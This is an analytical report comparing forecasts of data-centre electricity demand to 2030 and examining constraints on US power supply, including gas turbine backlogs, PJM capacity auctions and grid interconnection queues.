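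Estimates of capacity "at risk" can also include projects that were already unlikely to open by 2030. After the November 2026 elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US capacity was newly at risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is more than all the IT capacity in EPRI's High scenario for 2030, so most of it was unlikely to open by then regardless of the election results.

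IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* mentions more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in grid queues worldwide, but that total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries that would supply power, as well as data centres.

Counting facilities is even less informative, because data centres vary so much in size. The sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW. More than 3,400 data centres are announced or unfinished. At 50 MW each, 3,400 sites would need 170 GW. At 1,000 MW each, they would need 3,400 GW, well over twice what all American power plants can produce. A count also doesn't reflect how far along each project is, and it can include the same campus four times if a developer has proposed it in four places.

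### Extending past growth

*Scaling Intelligence*, which EPRI wrote with Epoch AI in August 2025, extends trends instead. Its first forecast concerns the power needed to train a single leading model. The computation used for the largest models has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. More efficient chips reduce the power this takes, and so do longer training runs, which spread the work over more days:

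growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If efficiency improves by 33% a year and runs lengthen by 10%, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or about 2.9 times a year. If efficiency improves by 52% and runs lengthen by 20%, it grows 2.3 times. The paper's range is 2.2 to 2.9, which also allows for uncertainty in the computing trend. Starting from around 100 MW in early 2025, a little under five years of growth at those rates gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030.

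The paper forecasts that power will grow faster than the historical rate of 2.2 times a year because it assumes that developers won't keep lengthening their training runs. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer who trains for too long loses to a competitor who starts later with better chips. But developers could respond to this limit on run length by using less computation instead of more power. Epoch AI acknowledges this uncertainty and that the forecast doesn't model limits on the power supply in detail.

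The second forecast covers all AI data centres. It starts from about 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and applies several growth rates:

- The computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3 times a year. Dividing by an efficiency gain of 1.4 leaves growth of 64% in power, for 120 GW by 2030.
- Growth of 70% a year in chip production, an aggressive expansion, gives 140 GW.
- Growth of 40% a year in the big cloud companies' spending gives 100 GW.
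- Bloomberg Intelligence expected spending to grow by only 5% a year, which gives 60 GW.

The paper assumes that half of each total is in the US, but one survey of AI supercomputers found 75% of their computing power there. The paper's headline figure of more than 50 GW of US AI capacity excludes the slowest case. In the paper's spending method, builders add 14 GW in 2025 and 40% more each year until the end of 2029. That adds up to about 160 GW rather than the paper's 100 GW.

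The starting point may be the weakest part of this forecast. Even the 70% growth rate would take 10 GW to only 17 GW by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 30 GW for that date from its chip count. The two methods differ, so some of the gap isn't real growth. But from 30 GW, growth of about 35% a year would pass 100 GW at the start of 2030.

### The forecasts on a common scale

The IEA expresses its forecasts as energy. Its *Energy and AI* report of April 2025 projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* gives the IEA forecast as "60 GW worldwide", which matches the increase from the 2024 average of 47 GW rather than the 2030 total.

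A year later, the IEA's forecast for 2030 data-centre consumption was almost unchanged at 950 TWh, although it expected consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. Total data-centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA. Reaching 950 TWh would take growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030, so the forecast implies a slight slowdown. If growth continued at 17% a year, consumption would be around 1,060 TWh in 2030, an average power draw of 121 GW.

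Lawrence Berkeley forecasts only to 2028, when it expects data centres to use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity, up from 4.4% in 2023. *Scaling Intelligence* converts those shares into two different ranges of installed capacity in the same table, 45 to 90 GW and 74 to 132 GW. Both are far above the average draw, which would be 31 to 55 GW if total US electricity use stayed at its 2023 level of about 4,000 TWh. The larger range therefore makes sense only if data centres run at around half of their capacity.

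| Forecaster | Published | Region and year | What the figure counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | May 2024 | US, 2030 | Energy, all data centres | Up to 9.1% of electricity |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | US, 2028 | Energy, all data centres | 6.7% to 12% of electricity |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | US, 2028 | Installed capacity, all data centres | 74 to 132 GW (also given as 45 to 90 GW) |
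| IEA | April 2025 | World, 2030 | Energy, all data centres | 945 TWh, or 108 GW on average |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US, 2030 | Capacity, AI only | Over 50 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | World, 2030 | Capacity, AI only | Over 100 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | One training run, 2030 | Peak power | 4 to 16 GW |
| EPRI | February 2026 | US, 2030 | Energy, all data centres | 380 to 790 TWh, or 43 to 90 GW on average |
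| Blanford and colleagues | 2026 | US, 2030 | IT capacity, all data centres | 56 to 132 GW |
| IEA | April 2026 | World, 2030 | Energy, all data centres | 950 TWh, or 108 GW on average |

The largest real disagreement in the table is between the IEA and the upper half of EPRI's range. If American data centres drew an average of 90 GW in 2030, they would account for five sixths of the IEA's world total, but the IEA's 2025 report put their share at 45%. The IEA expects total US electricity demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030 and data centres to account for about half of the increase. That implies roughly 200 TWh of new data-centre consumption, for a total of around 400 TWh. EPRI's Low scenario, in which developers finish only a quarter of the projects in advanced planning, has a total of 380 TWh.

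Whether to expect a US average of 45 GW or 90 GW depends largely on how many planned projects developers will finish. Recent projects provide some evidence on this.

### What builders have finished

Epoch AI's database of individual sites includes planned data centres only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. This excludes most speculative projects but limits the database's coverage to the next two or three years. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By early December it covered 99 sites with an estimated 46% of capacity and a total facility power of 20.4 GW.

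Scaling up from that share gives about 44 GW of AI capacity worldwide, compared with 30 GW from the chip count a year earlier. This cross-check is rough because Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for its coverage is 30% to 79%, which gives 26 to 68 GW, and because a site's share of computing isn't the same as its share of power. Still, the two methods use quite different inputs, and their results are consistent with rapid growth during 2026.

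The largest sites have grown fastest. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates equal growth by a factor of 2.3 a year for power and 3.3 for computing. Computing capacity per unit of power therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches the yearly improvement in chip efficiency.

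In December 2026 the largest data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an IT load of 1,246 MW. If the load of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 16 GW in January 2030. That single site would exceed the combined capacity of all seven Stargate sites under development for OpenAI, which is little more than 9 GW.

Even Epoch AI's careful site forecasts have been slightly too optimistic. When Epoch AI introduced its database in late 2025, it expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. By early December, three probably had: Colossus 2, the Amazon campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, and Stargate Abilene. The next two, owned by Meta and Microsoft, had IT loads of 676 and 636 MW, so their facility power would be below 1 GW even with a generous allowance for cooling.

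A large programme can have much of its capacity under construction and very little running, as at the Stargate sites. The figures are from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), with a later correction to the date for Abilene.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
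| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | unknown |

Abilene was the only Stargate site operating in April 2026. Epoch AI first estimated its running capacity at 0.6 GW, having identified four of the eight buildings as operational. Within a week, a post by Oracle, which owns the hardware, implied an IT load of 200 MW, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW, about 3% of the Stargate total. Satellite images can show that a building has a roof and chillers, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the chips inside are running.

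According to Epoch AI, Abilene had 824 MW of IT load by December and slightly more computing power than Epoch had projected for the finished site. The campus therefore reached roughly its full size about two and a half years after construction began, rather than the two years the developer had planned. A half-year delay inconveniences customers waiting for chips but makes little difference to a forecast for 2030.

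The New Mexico site may start later. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis moved their estimate of its first power from 2027 to 2029 because of trouble over a gas pipeline. In June 2026, however, Oracle still told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. If the 2029 estimate is right, the site could still contribute by 2030, but little time would remain to bring all 2.2 GW into service.

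Planned sites can also pass from one company to another. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW site. A tracker based on OpenAI's announcements would record a cancellation, although the grid near Abilene faces much the same load as under OpenAI's plan.

### Where "half of 2026 capacity" came from

A much more pessimistic claim about how much planned capacity would be completed spread widely in 2026. At the end of June, *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) stated, without giving a source, that nearly half of the 12 GW of US capacity planned for the year was "already facing delays or cancellations".

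The underlying count comes from the data firm Sightline Climate. Wang (2026) reported in *Data center outlook* on 24 February that about 140 projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Around 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed. Given that record, Wang wouldn't be surprised if 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity were delayed too.

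The original figure was therefore a forecast, made in February and based largely on one earlier year's experience. On 1 April Bloomberg published a version for the US alone, with 12 GW due in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, about 5 GW of that was under construction, while Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) puts the share at a third, or 4 GW. Other outlets then ran headlines about half of all data centres being cancelled.

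Sightline Climate (2026) described the capacity in its forecast as unlikely to come online before the end of the year. By that wording, a campus due in December that opens in January counts as delayed. Hiar (2026) reported in *Data center construction delays grow* that some of the projects might never be built, but cancellations were rare. Sightline had recorded nine in total, against 777 projects in its database.

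Even under the pessimistic forecast, 2026 would be a record year. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW were delayed, between 8 GW and about 11 GW would still open. The previous record was set in 2025, when builders opened nearly 6 GW, according to Axios.

Sightline allows 12 to 18 months for construction, so it is hard to see how 8 GW could open by December if only 5 GW had started by February. Either the forecast was too optimistic or the count left out a good deal of construction.

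Knuhtsen and colleagues think it was missing. They estimate that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites. They also report that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the cloud companies' own sites in North America and by less than 5% for space that companies lease. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, and most of its evidence is private. But Epoch AI's chip count supports their view. The count rose from roughly 10 GW at the start of 2025 to 30 GW at the end, an increase far larger than the 6 GW that Sightline recorded for the year. Chips not yet installed and differences in method could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

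A similar story from July, Patrizio's (2026) *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributes the estimate to a firm called Currence, but its figures match Sightline's from February: 777 projects, 190 GW announced, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction. It seems to contain no new count, so it can't serve as an update or as independent confirmation.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion as delayed or cancelled, according to Fortune (2026). That total is hard to convert into gigawatts, and some of the projects may also be in Sightline's count. Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online, Martucci (2026) reported in September in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

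A project can also finish well behind schedule and still be built quickly. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 MW building in four months and 100 MW by the end of the year. By mid-December, about 25 MW was running. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first building took 10 or 11 months, more than twice the promised time but still very fast for the industry.

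Finished data-centre space fills almost at once. The property firm CBRE found 10.9 GW of capacity in the main US markets in the first half of 2026, of which 1.4%, or about 150 MW, was vacant (Vincent, 2026). A customer whose building is late therefore has few alternatives while it waits.

Sightline counted 21.5 GW of US capacity announced for 2027, of which only 6.3 GW was under construction. In the spring of 2026, there was still time to start some of the remaining sites, because construction takes 12 to 18 months. A site due at the end of 2027 could start as late as the end of 2026 and still open on schedule, provided its developer already had the power, permits and equipment.

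## Whether enough power can be generated

In the Goldman Sachs paper, McConathy and Tofsky project a US power shortfall of 45 GW for data centres by 2028, which mostly reflects how soon data centres can get access to power. They also estimate that power companies will have to build 72 GW of new power plants for data centres through 2030.

### The 45 GW shortfall

The figure comes from a subtraction:

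65 GW needed − 6 GW of data centres under construction − 15 GW of available grid capacity = 44 GW

The chart in the Goldman paper shows 45 GW, presumably because of rounding.

The 65 GW is growth in data centre demand from 2025 to 2028, on top of existing use. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, a Morgan Stanley report (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), lists yearly additions of 11.2, 14.7, 18.2 and 21.2 GW, which total 65.2 GW. About 51 GW of that is for generative AI.

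The analysts subtract the 6 GW under construction, presumably because those sites have already arranged their power. The 15 GW is their estimate of what the existing grid can connect in the near term. They leave out power generated at the data centre and don't allow for flexible loads, which are customers that can cut their power use when the grid is strained. They consider new power plants only afterwards, as one of several ways to close the gap.

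Some of the other ways to shrink the 45 GW involve no new generation. Patkar and colleagues estimate that converting cryptocurrency mines could provide more than 10 GW, and that data centres next to existing nuclear plants could use 20 to 25 GW, or 10 to 15 GW if regulation hinders them. Converting a mine replaces one user of electricity with another, and a data centre that buys a reactor's output leaves the reactor's former customers to find power elsewhere.

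### Where the calculation came from

McConathy and Tofsky credit the chart to Goldman Sachs's research division and date it 12 January 2025, but it looks much more like Morgan Stanley's work. The July 2025 report by Patkar and colleagues has a chart with the same four labels and a gap of about 45 GW. *These are the key winners in America's AI-driven energy surge* (2025), an Investing.com article, reported Morgan Stanley's 45 GW figure on 3 June.

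The January date is also hard to reconcile with the bank's earlier estimate. Langer (2025), in *Finanshus*, quotes a December 2024 analysis in which Morgan Stanley estimated demand at about 57 GW and the gap at about 36 GW. Those figures circulated again in November 2025, so they are easy to mistake for a newer, lower estimate.

Morgan Stanley has revised the calculation repeatedly. Langer gives the November 2025 version, *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) gives the December version, and Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) gives the February version. In the pseudonymous newsletter *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, Waggs (2026) describes a spreadsheet that the bank sent to clients in June. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) gives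 the latest version, from October.

| Version | Period | Needed | Under construction | Grid capacity | Gap before workarounds | Gap after workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2025–28 | 57 GW | 6 GW | 12–15 GW | 36 GW | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 2025–28 | 65 GW | 6 GW | 15 GW | 45 GW | not given |
| November 2025 | to 2028 | 69 GW | 10 GW | 15 GW | 44 GW | 13 GW |
| December 2025 | 2025–28 | not given | not given | not given | 47 GW | not given |
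| February 2026 | to 2028 | 74 GW | not given | not given | 49 GW | not given |
| June 2026 | 2026–28 | 67.6 GW | 14.85 GW | 15 GW | 37.7 GW | 1–11 GW |
| October 2026 | 2026–28 | about 94 GW | not given | not given | not given | 32 GW |

The 32 GW in the last row is the gap that remains after the bank has counted gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power, so it is comparable with the 13 GW figure from November 2025, not the 45 GW. EconoTimes gives the new gap as 34% of what developers need, which implies a total need of about 94 GW.

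李 reports in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, that Morgan Stanley expects workarounds to include about 19 GW from gas turbines and engines at data centres between 2026 and 2028, and about 6 GW from Bloom Energy fuel cells. The bank has also cut the US share of global computing power in its model from 60% to 55% because it expects some projects to move abroad.

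Morgan Stanley's estimates for 2029 are harder to believe. EconoTimes reports a gap of about 72 GW by then, a figure unrelated to Goldman's 72 GW of new plants. 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026) reports 160 GW of new demand from 2026 to 2029 and a gap of 77 GW. If the 94 GW and the 160 GW count the same thing, demand would grow by 66 GW in 2029 alone, about as much as the bank expected over four years in its mid-2025 forecast.

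### How the gap moves when one term changes

Because the shortfall is what remains after subtraction, a modest error in demand produces a larger error in the gap.

| Change to the mid-2025 calculation | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 44 GW |
| Demand is 10% lower | 37.5 GW |
| 10 GW is under construction, not 6 GW | 40 GW |
| The grid can connect 30 GW, not 15 GW | 29 GW |
| Demand grows as the IEA expects | about 9 GW |

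The last row uses the IEA's forecast, which implies that US data centres will use roughly 200 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Morgan Stanley's global figures for 2028, 1,235 TWh of consumption and 188 GW of capacity, imply that data centres draw 75% of their capacity on average. At that rate, using another 200 TWh a year requires about 30 GW of capacity. Subtracting 6 GW and 15 GW leaves 9 GW, even with one more year of growth than in the bank's calculation.

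The disagreement is therefore mostly about demand. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1,235 TWh for 2028 is 30% more than the IEA expects the world's data centres to use in 2030. According to Waggs, the bank starts from planned chip shipments, works out how many servers they will fill, multiplies by each server's rated power, and adds storage and cooling. The bank therefore counts orders that the IEA may be too cautious about, but it also assumes that customers will take delivery of everything and plug it in. Waggs writes that the gap would halve if Nvidia's volumes in 2027 and 2028 slipped by 20%. This overstates the effect, because even a 20% cut to the whole 67.6 GW would reduce the June gap by only about 36%, to 24 GW.

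The bank's supply figures also look rough. It has used 15 GW of grid capacity in every version since mid-2025 whose figures are known, though utilities have kept building and connecting projects. Its figure for data centres under construction rose from 6 GW to 14.85 GW in about a year. The newer figure assumes that only 75% of 19.8 GW will be finished. If builders finished all of it, the June gap would fall by about 5 GW.

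Morgan Stanley also recommends shares in companies that would profit from a shortage, several of them in the same June 2025 note that gave the 45 GW figure. Its arithmetic may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want a second estimate. McKinsey's *Powering AI* offers some support, finding a short-term power shortfall likely and overbuilding unlikely, though McKinsey also has an interest because it consults for the power industry.

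### A shortfall doesn't mean falling output

The shortfall in the Goldman paper is a gap between US power supply and what developers want. Supply can grow every year and still leave such a gap, so some news reports on the paper were wrong to describe it as a projected drop in US power output.

American power plants generated about 4,300 TWh in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Electricity demand grew by 2.8% that year, and MarketScale reports that growth in 2025 was slower but still the second-fastest since 2000, excluding rebounds after recessions. The IEA expects demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030. Goldman's research division expects 3.2%, including power generated on customers' own sites, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure!* (2026). At those rates, the country would need to generate around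 4,800 to 5,200 TWh in 2030, up from 4,300 TWh in 2024.

### What 72 GW of new plants would produce

McConathy and Tofsky describe the 72 GW of new plants as equivalent to 72 large nuclear power plants. The two are equivalent only in nameplate capacity. Nearly two thirds of the new capacity is gas, and the rest is wind and solar. Most of the gas plants are peakers, which operators run only when demand is high. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, so it burns less fuel per unit of electricity and runs much more of the time.

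The capacity factors in this table are assumptions close to recent US averages.

| Type of plant | Capacity in the chart | Assumed capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 10 GW | 60% | 6.0 GW |
| Gas peakers | 37 GW | 12% | 4.4 GW |
| Wind | 5 GW | 34% | 1.7 GW |
| Solar | 21 GW | 24% | 5.0 GW |
| All new plants | 72 GW (rounded) | 24% | about 17 GW |
| 72 one-gigawatt reactors | 72 GW | 92% | about 66 GW |

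The planned mix would generate about 150 TWh a year, an average of about 17 GW and roughly a quarter of what the reactors would generate. This result depends heavily on the share of peakers. The Tribune, reporting on an earlier Goldman study, gives a mix of 30% combined-cycle gas, 30% peakers, 27.5% solar and 12.5% wind, which would raise average output to about 23 GW. Even if every gas plant were combined-cycle, average output would be about 35 GW, little more than half that of the reactors.

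Many existing plants could run for more hours to supply some of the growth in data-centre demand. Until February 2026, Goldman expected data centres worldwide to use 175% more electricity in 2030 than in 2023, with about half the increase in the US. The US increase would be about 360 TWh, more than twice what the 72 GW of new plants would generate, so existing plants would have to supply the rest. Every 100 GW of combined-cycle plants that went from a capacity factor of 60% to 70% would generate another 88 TWh a year.

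The date given for the 72 GW figure is also doubtful. The paper gives it as 12 January 2025, but *Powering America* (Cho, 2025) cites a Goldman forecast of the same date totalling 47 GW. Press reports in October 2025 gave a revised Goldman figure of 82 GW. The 72 GW estimate was most likely made between those two forecasts, in which case it was out of date when the paper appeared in May 2026.

In February 2026, Goldman raised its forecast of growth in data-centre electricity use from 175% to 220%, or 905 TWh, with about 60% of that growth in the US. Wallstreetcn reports that the update forecasts US data-centre capacity rising from 32 GW in 2025 to 95 GW in 2030. The 95 GW figure is for data centres, not power plants, so it doesn't replace the 82 GW, but it makes a return to 72 GW look unlikely.

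### Why the busiest hour matters most

Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, so they plan for the hours when demand is highest. US generation averaged about 490 GW in 2024, but demand in the lower 48 states reached a record of about 759 GW for an hour in July 2025. Many power plants are partly or wholly idle for most of the year because customers need them only during such peaks.

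Planners therefore count firm capacity, the part of a plant's capacity they can rely on when demand peaks. Solar panels produce a lot on a summer afternoon but nothing on a dark winter morning when people are heating their homes. A peaker burns little fuel over a year but will probably be available then. Suppose planners credit gas plants with 75% of their capacity, wind with 35% and solar with 10%. Goldman's 72 GW would then provide about 39 GW of firm capacity, including 28 GW from peakers, which explains why utilities might build so many plants that hardly run.

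A data centre that runs around the clock adds as much to demand in the busiest hour as in any other. Grids typically need at least 15% more generation than peak demand to cover breakdowns and extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal (2026). One more gigawatt of constant demand therefore requires about 1.15 GW of available generation, unless the data centre can cut its use when asked.

Goldman Sachs projected in May 2026 that data centres' share of US summer peak demand would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. Samantha Dart, who co-leads the bank's commodities research, had said in January that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030.

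The strain on power supply varies widely between regions. The American Public Power Association, summarising Goldman's analysis, lists the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest as the regions at higher risk because they plan too few power plants for the data centres expected there. Texas and Georgia have many more plants coming, so their spare capacity should shrink only slightly. Tennessee, New England and Florida already have so little spare capacity that they will probably get fewer data centres. A surplus in Texas wouldn't help Virginia much, because the transmission lines between regions can carry only a limited amount of power.

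PJM operates the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, including northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres. It holds auctions for firm capacity, in which it pays power plant owners to be available in a future year, whether or not they generate much. In the December 2025 auction, for the year beginning June 2027, the price reached the permitted maximum of $333.44 per megawatt per day. The price for the year beginning June 2024 was $28.92.

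Even at the maximum price, PJM bought 6.6 GW less than its reliability standard required. The expected reserve was 14.8%, against a target of 20%. A heatwave or a run of breakdowns in 2027 is therefore more likely to force cuts than PJM's planners consider acceptable, though PJM won't necessarily run out of power. PJM attributed about 5.1 GW of the increase in forecast peak demand since the previous auction to data centres. Without that increase, most of the deficit would disappear. The auction will cost customers about $16.4 billion, much of which will go to existing plants.

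The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, forecast in its 2025 long-term assessment that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than it had forecast a year earlier. Data centres account for much of the increase. Utilities supply the demand figures, so the forecast has some of the same weaknesses as their connection queues, but planners who discount it too heavily risk having too few power plants in a decade.

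### Gas plants and the wait for turbines

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that natural gas will provide most of the additional supply if policies stay as they are. Gas is plentiful in the US, and gas plants can run at any hour. However, the permits and transmission for a new plant take 5 to 7 years, according to a Goldman report hosted by Visual Capitalist (2025).

Turbine supply has become a separate cause of delay. MSCI's *Can US Utilities Meet AI's Need for Speed?* (2026) describes order backlogs that run through 2029. Deloitte reported in 2025 that gas projects without equipment contracts were unlikely to be available until the 2030s. A utility that decides in late 2026 to build a large gas plant and has no turbine reserved should probably not count on it before 2031.

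Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they built too many factories for a gas boom that ended in the early 2000s. GE Vernova, the largest American maker, had 83 GW of orders and reserved production slots at the end of 2025. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year from 2026, a rate at which the backlog alone would take just over four years to clear. It planned to increase production to 24 GW a year from 2028, but customers worldwide would share the extra 4 GW, and a turbine that leaves the factory in 2029 still has to be installed and tested.

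S&P Global expects 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the US grid from 2025 to 2030. That is about twice what it expected before the data-centre boom, but less than the additional demand. Goldman's mix includes 47 GW of gas plants for data centres alone. This would take 72% to 85% of S&P's total and leave little for new factories, electric heating or the replacement of old plants. Some of the turbines that developers buy for their own sites come from the same manufacturers that supply grid plants.

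Labour may set a similar limit. 李 cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the existing workforce can install only about 10 to 20 GW of gas capacity a year. Installing 10 GW a year for six years would add about as much as S&P expects the country to build.

S&P expects the shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029, when supply begins to catch up. PJM has given some projects priority for connection, but most of the new gas plants among them won't operate before 2029. Until then, most of the additional supply will come from uprates, improvements that let existing plants produce more. Texas has offered support for new gas plants, but S&P expects little effect there before 2029 either.

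### Solar power and batteries

Solar farms and batteries can be ready in about the time it takes to build a data centre. Deloitte found that renewables and batteries made up 92% of the generating capacity that developers planned to add to the US grid in 2025. That figure is a share of nameplate capacity, so it overstates the share of new energy these sources would supply.

Running a data centre on solar power around the clock takes a lot of equipment. A constant load of 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. Generating that much on an average day takes about 4.2 GW of panels at a capacity factor of 24%. If the panels cover the load directly for eight hours, batteries have to supply 16 GWh over the other sixteen, equivalent to 4 GW of the common type that can run for four hours. In winter, or during a cloudy week, the site would need more panels and batteries, or power from elsewhere.

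Cost may not be the obstacle. Wallstreetcn reports a Goldman estimate that a mix of clean sources reliable enough for a data centre costs about $40 more per megawatt-hour than ordinary power, rising to about $48 as tax incentives run out. For a data centre drawing a constant gigawatt, that adds $350 million to $420 million a year, or around 1% of the $40 billion to $50 billion that the data centre costs.

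Space and transmission are harder to obtain. Deloitte says the lines that bring renewable power to customers can take over a decade to build. Batteries, however, can be installed near customers, and they are well suited to short peaks in demand. A four-hour battery that charges at noon can replace a peaker plant on a hot evening, but it can't supply a region through a three-day cold spell. Adding batteries to a grid that already has spare energy at night may therefore help data centres sooner than supplying each one from its own solar farm.

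### Keeping old plants and restarting reactors

The fastest way to have more firm capacity in 2028 is to keep existing plants open. S&P reports that utilities and regional power markets have been extending the lives of existing plants. In May 2025, the US Department of Energy also ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which has a capacity of about 1.4 GW, to stay open just before it was due to close. The department then repeatedly renewed the order.

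Delaying closures would leave the grid with more capacity than forecasts assumed, but no more than it has today. Old coal plants also break down more often, and their owners may have put off repairs because they expected to close them. Keeping 20 GW of coal open could make a large difference to reserves in 2028, but meeting growing demand would still require new plants.

Restarting closed reactors adds capacity, but very few are suitable. Owners have planned three restarts: Palisades in Michigan, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (now called Crane) and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Their combined capacity is about 2.2 GW, roughly the planned size of the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Crane's owner aimed for 2027 and Duane Arnold's for 2029.

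New reactors will open too late to add much power by 2030. Cho expects nuclear power to have little effect before the 2030s, because projects take a long time and could run over budget. Langer counted no reactors under construction in the US in November 2025, compared with 29 in China. Construction of the last two large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. At that pace, a reactor started at the end of 2026 would open around 2037. Smaller factory-built reactors may eventually be faster to build, but to change the supply of power in 2030, their developers would have to complete a first American plant and then build many copies within four years.

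## Connecting data centres to the grid

A region with spare generating capacity can still be unable to supply a new data centre, because each line and substation between the power plants and the data centre can carry only a limited amount of power. According to Song and colleagues, grid operators usually calculate the spare capacity of a line or substation by subtracting what they have already promised to others from its thermal limit (the most it can carry without overheating). They then compare the result with the most the new customer could draw at the yearly peak.

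Suppose a substation can carry 500 MW and the utility has already promised 450 MW of that to other customers. A new customer asking for 100 MW is 50 MW short, even if the actual flow exceeds 400 MW on only a few hot afternoons a year. Under the usual rules, the new customer waits for a bigger substation.

### From application to switch-on

A large customer first applies to the local utility, stating how much power it wants, where and by when. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network, simulate the busiest hours and the failure of important lines or power plants, and list the equipment that would overload. Customers who want full power even at peak hours are far more likely to need new transformers, circuit breakers or heavier wires (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, *Rethinking Load Growth*, Duke University, 2025).

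The customer and the utility then sign an agreement on costs. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes several recent ones, including a November 2025 contract between Amazon and PECO, a Pennsylvania utility. The customer generally has to provide financial security, pay a charge if it uses less power than it promised, and pay a fee if it pulls out. The security often covers the expected cost of serving the customer for ten years.

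Construction is usually the longest stage. A substation's large transformers take two or three years, and a new transmission line takes five to ten. The operator then tests the connection. PJM, the operator whose grid includes northern Virginia, has also proposed requiring data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, because the sudden loss of demand if many switched to backup power at once could destabilise the grid.

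Song and colleagues put the total wait in Virginia at seven years, most of which is probably spent on construction. PJM (2026) projects that its studies will take about two years under the current process. That leaves around five years for contracts, equipment and building, so faster studies would help but couldn't cut the wait to two years.

### The queue for plants and the queue for customers

Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues for a grid connection, and news reports often confuse the two. The median power plant waited 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress. Long waits for power plants can also delay data centres, because a utility may be unable to accept a large customer until a new plant can supply it.

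Grid operators have been changing the rules for connecting power plants for several years, but by June 2026 there was no evidence that they were processing requests faster, according to the industry group Advanced Energy United, cited in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026). PJM now has a fast track for up to ten plants a year, each of at least 250 MW and able to open within three years. PJM expects the process to take about ten months from request to connection agreement. The fast track expires at the end of 2027.

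In November 2026 PJM proposed to study power plants and large customers together, in one year instead of two, because separate studies would miss cases where a new plant near a new data centre might remove the need for some upgrades. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow down both groups. He directs transmission policy at an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members would have to use the queue.

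### How strong the case for delivery is

Gillett argues that the US doesn't have an energy shortage and that the main obstacle is connecting data centres, and the plants to power them, to the grid. He blames the backlog of studies and the practice of serving applicants in the order they applied, which leaves valuable projects stuck behind less important ones.

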